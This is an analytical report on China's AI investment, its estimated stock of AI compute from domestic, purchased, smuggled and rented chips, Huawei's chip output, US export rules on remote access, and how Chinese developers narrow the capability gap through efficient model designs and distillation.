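In July the planning commission forecast twice as much, four trillion yuan ($589 billion) of direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, mainly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). That is about $118 billion a year. Annual American spending is therefore 12 times China's by Bloomberg's figure and six times by the planning commission's. Comparing one year of American spending with the full five-year total of two trillion yuan gives a misleading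 ratio of two and a half.

### Why state spending is hard to total

The published totals count different things, and none measures only state spending on AI. The industry ministry's September 2026 plan calls for investing 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030, according to eHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026), but the plan covers the whole information and communication sector. Government-owned venture funds had raised about 6.2 trillion yuan by the end of 2021, according to the Taipei Times (2022), but that money was for every kind of business, and funds may not invest all the money they raise.

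The data firm PitchBook counts investment deals instead. Its figures, reported in JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), show that state-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025. This is good evidence that the state has become a much more active investor, but the count gives a 1% stake the same weight as a 50% stake. PitchBook also puts all Chinese AI deals at $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024. That total mixes state and private money, and it leaves out vouchers, cheap land and data centres that cities build for themselves.

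Adding up different forms of public spending can count the same money twice. Suppose a city-owned company builds a data centre for 100 million yuan, and the city then issues vouchers that cover 40 million yuan of its customers' rent. A researcher who adds the two will report 140 million yuan of public spending, but the public paid only 100 million, because the other 40 million went from the city to its own company.

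Loan totals overstate how much the state contributes. Paul Triolo notes in DigiChina's forum that lending to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Borrowers have to repay most of that, so the state contributes only any discount on the interest plus whatever it loses on bad loans. Nobody will know the size of those losses for years.

### What a state shareholding shows

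Central and local governments also want shares in AI startups. Graylin reports that companies planning to expand abroad often resist, because a state shareholder can be a liability there. His description of DeepSeek as partially state-owned is accurate but can easily mislead.

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, raising more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026) describes the unusual terms. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about $3 billion. Companies such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, which gave them no votes and locked up their money for five years. Only the National AI Industry Investment Fund could invest in DeepSeek directly, with voting rights and no lock-up. It paid around $150 million, about 2%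 of the money raised, which would buy roughly 0.3% of the company at that valuation.

CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) estimates that Liang kept about 84% control, so the state fund cannot outvote him. The fund does have privileged access, and its special terms suggest that either the state insisted on a vote or Liang thought it wise to offer one. Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026) reports that state-backed investors also joined a second round in October, which raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). The state's share is therefore probably larger now.

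Even these basic facts were hard to establish. In May, Fortune (2026) named the Big Fund as the lead investor, which does not match later accounts. DeepSeek has no routine duty to publish its finances, and some of the best public evidence came from a stock exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker. Korrun disclosed in July that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% stake in DeepSeek (AsiaOne, *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*). That price implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan.

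Shareholdings are a poor measure of control in a party-state. The government can influence a company without owning shares if the company depends on it for licences, computing power and permission to list on a stock exchange. A company with no state investors may therefore be just as obedient as DeepSeek. In April 2026 the government reportedly began requiring strategic AI companies to get approval before taking American investment, whoever their shareholders were. Even a large state stake may mean only that a city government wanted the company's headquarters and the jobs that came with it.

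### Fragmented authoritarianism

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how China decided on large energy projects, including the Three Gorges Dam. They found that below the top leaders, ministries and provinces shared power and often held equal rank, so they could not simply give each other orders. Projects moved forward through bargaining and could stall for years without it. Scholars call this system fragmented authoritarianism. The top leaders' decisions change as they pass through organisations with their own interests.

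Some argue that tighter Party control has made the idea obsolete. Since 2018 Xi has moved important decisions from ministries to higher-ranking Party commissions, including, since 2023, one for science and technology. His anti-corruption campaigns have also made open resistance dangerous. In November 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member, whom many saw as friendly to technology companies. They did not name any company in the notice, so the case may have nothing to do with AI, but it will have reminded other local leaders that high rank does not protect them.

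The evidence on AI partly supports both sides. Nearly all provinces have rushed to pursue AI rather than bargaining over whether to do so, as they once did over dams, which suggests that the central government can set the direction almost at will. But Xi was still warning against duplication 15 months after he first complained about it, so he seems to find it much harder to restrain local officials than to get them to act.

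Tighter control may even have made the duplication worse. Officials whose careers depend on pleasing the centre have good reason to follow its latest priority and little to report that their city's new data centre is half empty. Under the older, looser system, a sceptical province might have been slow to comply, which would have saved some money.

The planned data-centre network should provide a clearer test of how fragmented China's system is. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China reads the Five-Year Plan as an attempt to take back central control over where data centres go. Planners want to connect the scattered ones by 2028, according to Bloomberg. Cities, state telecoms firms and perhaps private companies would have to share machines they paid for and would rather keep for themselves. If they do so on schedule, it will be much harder to argue that the system is still fragmented.

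## How much computing power China has

Outsiders don't know how many AI chips China's scattered data centres hold. The government publishes a national total in a unit that is hard to interpret, and smugglers publish nothing. Analysts therefore estimate the parts separately and add them up:

compute China can use = chips made at home + chips bought legally + chips smuggled in + chips rented abroad

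In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria worked through this sum in spring 2026 and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made at home | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports, shipment estimates |
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
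| Smuggled in | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Indictments, press investigations |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Tender documents, reports on single data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Legal chip purchases are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD are publicly traded companies that report their sales. China bought roughly 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted them in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in a year before new rules stopped those sales. Nvidia's next design, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. China bought almost 1.5 million H20s before April 2025.

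Those 1.5 million chips count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but this unit leaves out memory speed. Zakaria used Epoch AI's method, which divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Arithmetic speed matters most in training. When a model answers users, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. The H20 has fast memory, so Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than the H100 for this work.

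Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents made in China. Alibaba's chip unit is next with about 70,000, followed by Cambricon with 44,000. The number of chips is fairly certain, but it is less clear whether they reach their advertised speeds in use.

Rented compute is the largest and least certain part of Zakaria's estimate. He began with known clusters, especially one in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. He then added ranges for data centres elsewhere and applied a multiplier to account for those nobody has found. He also asked the four biggest American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would tell him.

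The published range for the total is probably too wide. It almost exactly matches the sum of the four estimates' low ends, 1.75 million, and the sum of their high ends, 4.82 million. The true figure would be near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives 2.2 to 4 million. The wider range does allow for things the sum ignores, such as burned-out chips.

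### Checking the total against demand

In a companion article published a day later, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China would need for the AI it already runs. He and Zakaria compared numbers only after both had finished.

Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. He assumed that chips in service are busy 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 for these services. For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, raised that by half in case of under-reporting, and scaled it up to all of China's developers. This gave 298 million chip-hours a year, enough to occupy 128,000 chips that train for four months of the year. Services and training together therefore require at least about 558,000 chips. He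 also assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, since many are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total.

The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because Corvino seems to have counted idle time twice. His figure of 558,000 chips already includes idle ones. By his own figures, about 271,000 chips are working at any given moment, with 237,000 serving users and an average of about 34,000 used for training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives only 1.4 million chips. If China has 2.8 million, fewer than one in ten is working at any moment, which would be low even for a country with half-empty data centres.

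Other parts of the estimate are guesses too. Corvino is least confident about the 45,000 H100-equivalents he allowed for government surveillance, military-related and industrial AI, partly because there is almost no public evidence of military use. The demand estimate therefore makes a total of tens of millions unlikely, but it is too uncertain to distinguish between one million and three million.

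### Why one estimate is 5% and another 14%

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Zakaria's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14% of a world total of roughly 20 million. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI's covers only the chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that Chinese customers obtained through official channels, which total about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

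Rented chips account for nearly three-fifths of the remaining gap of about 1.7 million, smuggled chips for about a quarter, and chips from smaller Chinese makers for roughly a tenth. The world total already includes smuggled and rented chips, since Nvidia sold them, so counting them in China's share means subtracting them from another country's.

More than half of the compute in Zakaria's sum is therefore either smuggled or rented. American controls have probably limited how much compute Chinese companies own, and their share of the world's chips has fallen over time, but smuggling and renting have more than doubled the compute they can use. The 14% figure better reflects what Chinese developers could use at the end of 2025, while 5% is closer to what they could rely on if the United States stopped both the smuggling and the renting and the smuggled chips wore out.

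### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, but the top of its range is more than five times the bottom. The central estimate is higher than Zakaria's figure but well inside his range. It combines two methods, one for chips that leave legal supply chains and one for chips on sale in China.

The first method starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion or disappearance of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of these. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed appears to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Analysts then have to guess what share of all smuggling has been detected. The total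 would be 375,000 chips if that share is 80%, and three million if it is 10%. Epoch AI used a central guess of 25%, made a deduction for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and got 530,000.

For the second method, the analysts multiplied the number of dealers in China by how many chips each sells, and got 700,000. The two methods are useful checks on each other, but some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates.

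A single new case can change these estimates considerably. Zakaria raised his figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of the Supermicro indictment. Both his estimate and Epoch's draw on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, which gave a central estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024. Because they share this source, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

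Trade records provide a more independent test. A server shipped from Malaysia to China should appear as an export in Malaysia's customs data and an import in China's. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers would leave a gap like this if they hid the destination from Malaysian officials but declared the servers truthfully in China, where selling the chips is legal and they would have little reason to lie. Honest traders could also cause part of the gap by sending servers through a third country. If the missing $3.2 billion consisted entirely of smuggled servers, with as much computing power per dollar as in the Supermicro case, they would provide about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

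Direct records show much less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia since 2023. Together, the chips and shipments were worth about $15 million, less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro case. An analyst who counted only chips named in public documents would conclude that smuggling is negligible.

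### The official total

A reader commenting on Zakaria's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration. According to the speech, China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. That is 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the operations. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and 67 trillion on 32-bit numbers. The official total could therefore equal about 0.8 million, 1.6 million or 24 million H100s.

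The last figure is more than the whole world had, so it is surely wrong here, although Chinese officials do sometimes count in 32-bit operations. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a national target for 2025 of 300 exaflops in that unit, which is not directly comparable with the 1,590 figure. The 16-bit reading is the most plausible, and its 1.6 million is close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China. This agreement makes both estimates slightly more credible, though nobody outside the government knows whether officials counted smuggled chips or machines that were not yet running.

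Analysts can check individual sites with satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* examines a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, using cooling equipment to estimate its electrical power and blurred fan blades to tell which buildings were running. Assuming that about 76% of the racks were full, it estimates that the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips in August 2026. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. The images don't show who uses the chips, and they are little help with small clusters in ordinary buildings.

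### How Huawei makes an AI chip

Huawei designs its Ascend chips, and other companies make most of the parts. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC prints circuits on silicon wafers, then cuts the wafers into logic dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. Export controls keep the most advanced printing machines out of China, so SMIC makes fine patterns by passing wafers through older machines several times, which is slower and causes more defects. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the previous model, the 910C, had two of about 665.

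Other companies make high-bandwidth memory by stacking thin memory dies and connecting the layers with tiny vertical wires. A packaging company then places the stacks beside the logic dies on a sheet of silicon with thousands of very short connections. Ordinary memory is slower because it sits further away and has fewer connections. Each chip needs both parts, so a surplus of logic dies is of little use without memory.

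Memory is the scarcer part, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign memory stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024, but Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce such stacks.

The study estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half are a version of the 950 for processing users' prompts, with slower memory similar to that in phones. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs with foreign memory from the stockpile or smugglers. Only 240,000 have Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 have memory smugglers brought in during 2026.

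Nvidia should make 5.9 million chips in the same year, about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, averaging nearly four H100-equivalents each, compared with 0.6 for Huawei's. Huawei's total would therefore be 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, the share reaches only 6%. Huawei's output would still nearly double the stock of Chinese-made chips in Zakaria's calculation. But if China added only those chips in 2026 and the rest of the world added only Nvidia's, China's share of world compute would drop from 14% to below 9%.

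Without foreign or phone-type memory, Huawei might produce only around 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. This forecast assumes that CXMT increases the wafers it uses for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, and that Huawei gets 75% of that memory at first and 65% later. Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would shrink from 73 times to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, so its overall lead would only halve, from about 200 times to 100.

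### Could China catch up faster?

The optimistic case for China's chip output is that SMIC could make far more logic dies than Huawei has memory for, so new memory supplies would raise output quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thinks Huawei's Ascend chips require at most 20,000. But smuggling is unlikely to provide enough memory for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

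Domestic production could make more difference by 2030. In an optimistic scenario from the same study, Chinese memory output grows 18-fold from the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. In the study, this still counts as a failure to catch up, because Nvidia could make about seven times as much in 2028. But Huawei's 2030 output alone would be at least four times all the compute in Zakaria's estimate. China could therefore fall further behind Nvidia and still have enough chips to train much larger models than it does today.

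Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, Liao argues that analysts should judge whole systems instead of single chips. Huawei's next system connects up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. But data in Huawei's system may have to pass through several shared links, so the system's performance depends on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

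Chinese chips have a mixed record in training AI models. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, which Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan's claim is accurate, large training runs on Chinese chips are already possible, though they may still be slower or more expensive than on Nvidia's.

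Buying chips may be China's quickest way to get more compute. In January 2026 the United States began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes the conditions, which include a ban on military use and a cap on exports at half the computing power shipped to American customers. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so three million would roughly double Zakaria's total. But Beijing also limits purchases of Nvidia chips, so American permission does not guarantee sales.

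### Training abroad

Chinese developers can also train models in other countries. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and bring the models back to China. Customs checks for chips would not have detected this, because the engineers carried none.

The delay in sending data to and from China is probably not much of a barrier to using rented foreign chips for large training runs, as a reader argued in response to Zakaria, who had suspected that it was. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so their distance from China hardly matters. China's limits on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. Moonshot does train its models on rented chips and prefers foreign providers, according to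 The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent advanced chips from a foreign owner, even though selling the same chips to a company with a Chinese parent required a US licence, as Holland & Knight (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because nothing was shipped to the customer.

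A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November removed much of that difference. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or certain other countries. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either its 8-bit or 16-bit speed, so this measure avoids the ambiguity in China's exaflop total.

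The limit is about 750 H100s. A data centre just below it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's reported training run in about five months, but would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so a developer can't avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster into smaller connected ones. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

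The rule has gaps. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exemption for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products. Officials may also find it hard to check what a customer runs on rented chips. The rule may face a legal challenge as well. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough.

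A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute. That person thought its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027, and that capacity in China could not replace the lost compute. Moonshot has looked for more chips to rent in Europe, but the American rule applies there too. An anonymous forecast is weak evidence of what will happen, but the shortage is real. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot suspended new subscriptions to Kimi K3 in July because it lacked the compute to meet demand.

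The delay at Z.ai, another Beijing developer, is harder to attribute to the rule. Its GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. One source thought the rule could push the model's release into 2027.

The full effect will take time to appear because on 1 December BIS gave some data centres that already serve Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS said it would decide on licences case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If BIS refused every licence and nobody evaded the rule, Zakaria's 2.8 million would drop to 1.8 million. The loss would be uneven. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do.

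### How many frontier models could China train?

In practice, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² useful operations a year. The table shows how many very large training runs Chinese developers could complete each year if they used a tenth of the available compute for them. That share is a little more than the 7% that pre-training is projected to use at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026.

| H100-equivalents available | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP | Runs the size of Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
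|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million (Epoch AI's count of owned chips) | 14 | 3 |
| 1.8 million (ChinaTalk's low end, or its central estimate without rented chips) | 23 | 4 or 5 |
| 2.8 million (ChinaTalk's central estimate) | 35 | 7 |
| 4.8 million (ChinaTalk's high end) | 61 | 12 |

On these assumptions, China could complete several training runs the size of Grok 4's even at the low end, though Grok 4's size is uncertain and newer frontier runs may well be larger. The share of compute that goes to training matters more than the number of chips. Corvino's estimate of 298 million chip-hours a year for all Chinese training equals about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok 4's training run alone. That is only about 1% of what 2.8 million chips could do in a year, though his figure is probably too low for 2026 because he based it on a model released in 2024.

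The chips also have to work together. Completing a training run as large as Grok 4's in 100 days takes about 145,000 H100-equivalents in one closely connected cluster. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with 81,000, would need about six months, even if one developer could use the whole site and its Ascend chips ran as efficiently as H100s.

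## How Chinese developers keep up, and how far behind they are

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai, two of China's leading developers, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it was between three and seven months behind the best American models by most measures. Chinese developers stay this close partly by getting more out of each chip and partly by learning from rivals that have already run the experiments. But greater efficiency narrows the gap only if the company with less compute benefits more. If two companies both double their efficiency, the one that started with ten times as much compute still has ten times as much effective compute.

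### Mixture-of-experts models

A conventional language model uses all of its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Only active parameters count in the formula 6 × N × D, so training DeepSeek-V3 took about an eighteenth of the computation needed for a conventional model of the same total size. The true saving is smaller, because a conventional model that large would probably have been more capable.

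Kimi K3 takes the idea further. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and a router that picks 16 of 896 experts, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. Moonshot also changed how information passes through the model's layers. The company says K3 turns compute and data into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2.

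The whole model still has to sit in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Storing the weights alone would fill the memory of 20 H100 chips. The design therefore saves arithmetic but not memory, which is the scarcer of the two in Chinese chip production. American developers use it too, including OpenAI in its open-weight gpt-oss models, so it can't explain by itself how Chinese companies keep up.

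Efficient designs help make Chinese models cheap, but much of the price advantage disappears when they are compared with American models of similar ability. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gives the average cost of a task in Artificial Analysis's tests as $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for K3 and $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable, but these models are not equally good. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an inexpensive American model of similar ability. CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

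### R1 and borrowed discoveries

DeepSeek also found cheaper ways to do post-training. To judge whether a model's attempt at a problem went better than expected, developers often trained a second large model to predict the result. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does without the second model. The first model attempts the same problem several times, and the software compares each attempt with the others:

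advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems it can solve only some of the time.

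DeepSeek used this method to turn V3 into R1. On a set of tests compiled by SemiAnalysis, V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025), R1 arrived four months after OpenAI announced o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 ten times as much, but its figure for o1 is a guess. It also warns that many claims about how little R1 cost are exaggerated.

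OpenAI did not publish o1's training method, but its announcement showed that the approach worked, and several laboratories had reasoning models within months. In biology, a small group of academics similarly came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

Copying helps only so much, because a follower still has to work out the details and complete a training run of perhaps three months, while the leader continues to improve. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could simply copy the answers. American developers can also use Chinese discoveries, such as GRPO and a method for compressing a model's record of earlier text, both published by DeepSeek. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying discoveries,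 or making new ones faster, gives the poorer companies enough advantage to overcome a tenfold gap.

Both activities depend on skilled researchers, many of whom trained in China. For example, researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019. Chinese companies have trouble competing for people who have gone abroad. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic but $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so China's AI companies rely largely on graduates of Chinese universities who remain in the country.

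### Distillation

A developer distils a rival's model by sending it many prompts and training its own model on the useful answers. DeepSeek demonstrated the technique openly by distilling R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics contest. After distillation, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used to pre-train V3, are enough to distil R1.

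Its rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of tasks several-fold, but less than tenfold. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 6.5 months implies something similar. If each doubling of compute accounts for an equal share of its 13 months for a 16-fold advantage, 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold saving. The two estimates are not independent, because both use DeepSeek's experiments. Distillation can't replace all the trial and error by which a model learns to reason, so a developer still needs compute for some of it.

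In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. According to PJ Media's *Chinese Company Releases AI Model That Is Fueling Awe* (2026), Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, seeking Claude's skills in coding, computer vision and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out multi-step tasks). At about 1,200 tokens each, those exchanges would total about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, which would be less than 1% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training text but a substantial amount for post-training.

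If Anthropic's count is right, these amounts are large enough to matter. But the count comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check and which show what customers asked for, not what they did with the answers. The accusation came five months before Kimi K3's release, so it is only indirect evidence about that model.

Less than a week after K3's release, the White House stepped up its own accusations and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). The most prominent American response was an open letter against restrictions on open models, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared. By the weekend 235 companies had signed it, including Google and OpenAI. Someone can agree with the letter and still believe that Moonshot copied Claude. The developers' legal position is weaker than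 the word "theft" implies, because they complain of broken terms of service rather than infringed copyright.

Beijing denies the accusations, and others think copying can't explain the quality of the models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, described Kimi as genuinely capable in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The accusations and Ball's view can both be true, because a company needs considerable skill to turn another model's answers into a good model of its own.

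In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 looks for signs of distillation in the pace of progress. Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's main index since the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could be the reason, but it may also be easier to follow than to lead, or the tests in the index may suit the kind of training that Chinese developers do. The analyst does not consider the pace of progress a good way to detect distillation.

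### From test scores to months

To measure a capability lag, an analyst first has to put models of different ages on one scale. CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model succeeds is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), are e raised to the power θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports abilities in points, with 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds:

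ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave it 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times (10^1.15) as high. GPT-5.5 would have a 61% chance of solving a task where V4 Pro has a 10% chance, 93% where V4 Pro has 50%, and 99% where V4 Pro has 90%. Two models can therefore look almost equal on easy tests and very different on hard ones.

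The single score does not describe every subject equally well. V4 Pro solved 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 71%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about five times V4 Pro's. Averages tend to understate the ratio for individual tasks, since they include some that both models solve easily and some that neither can do. But in one mathematics contest, both models scored 96%.

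CAISI then found that V4 Pro had about the same ability as GPT-5, an American model released about eight months earlier, and therefore put the lag at eight months.

### Why the answers differ

The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. DeepSeek and the American CAISI could each be biased, though CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, ran the model on servers it rented, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check the set-up. Outsiders with no stake in either set of tests also disagreed. The blogger yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put V4 Pro 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covered only cyber skills and put the lag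 at five months on short tasks and longer on simulated attacks.

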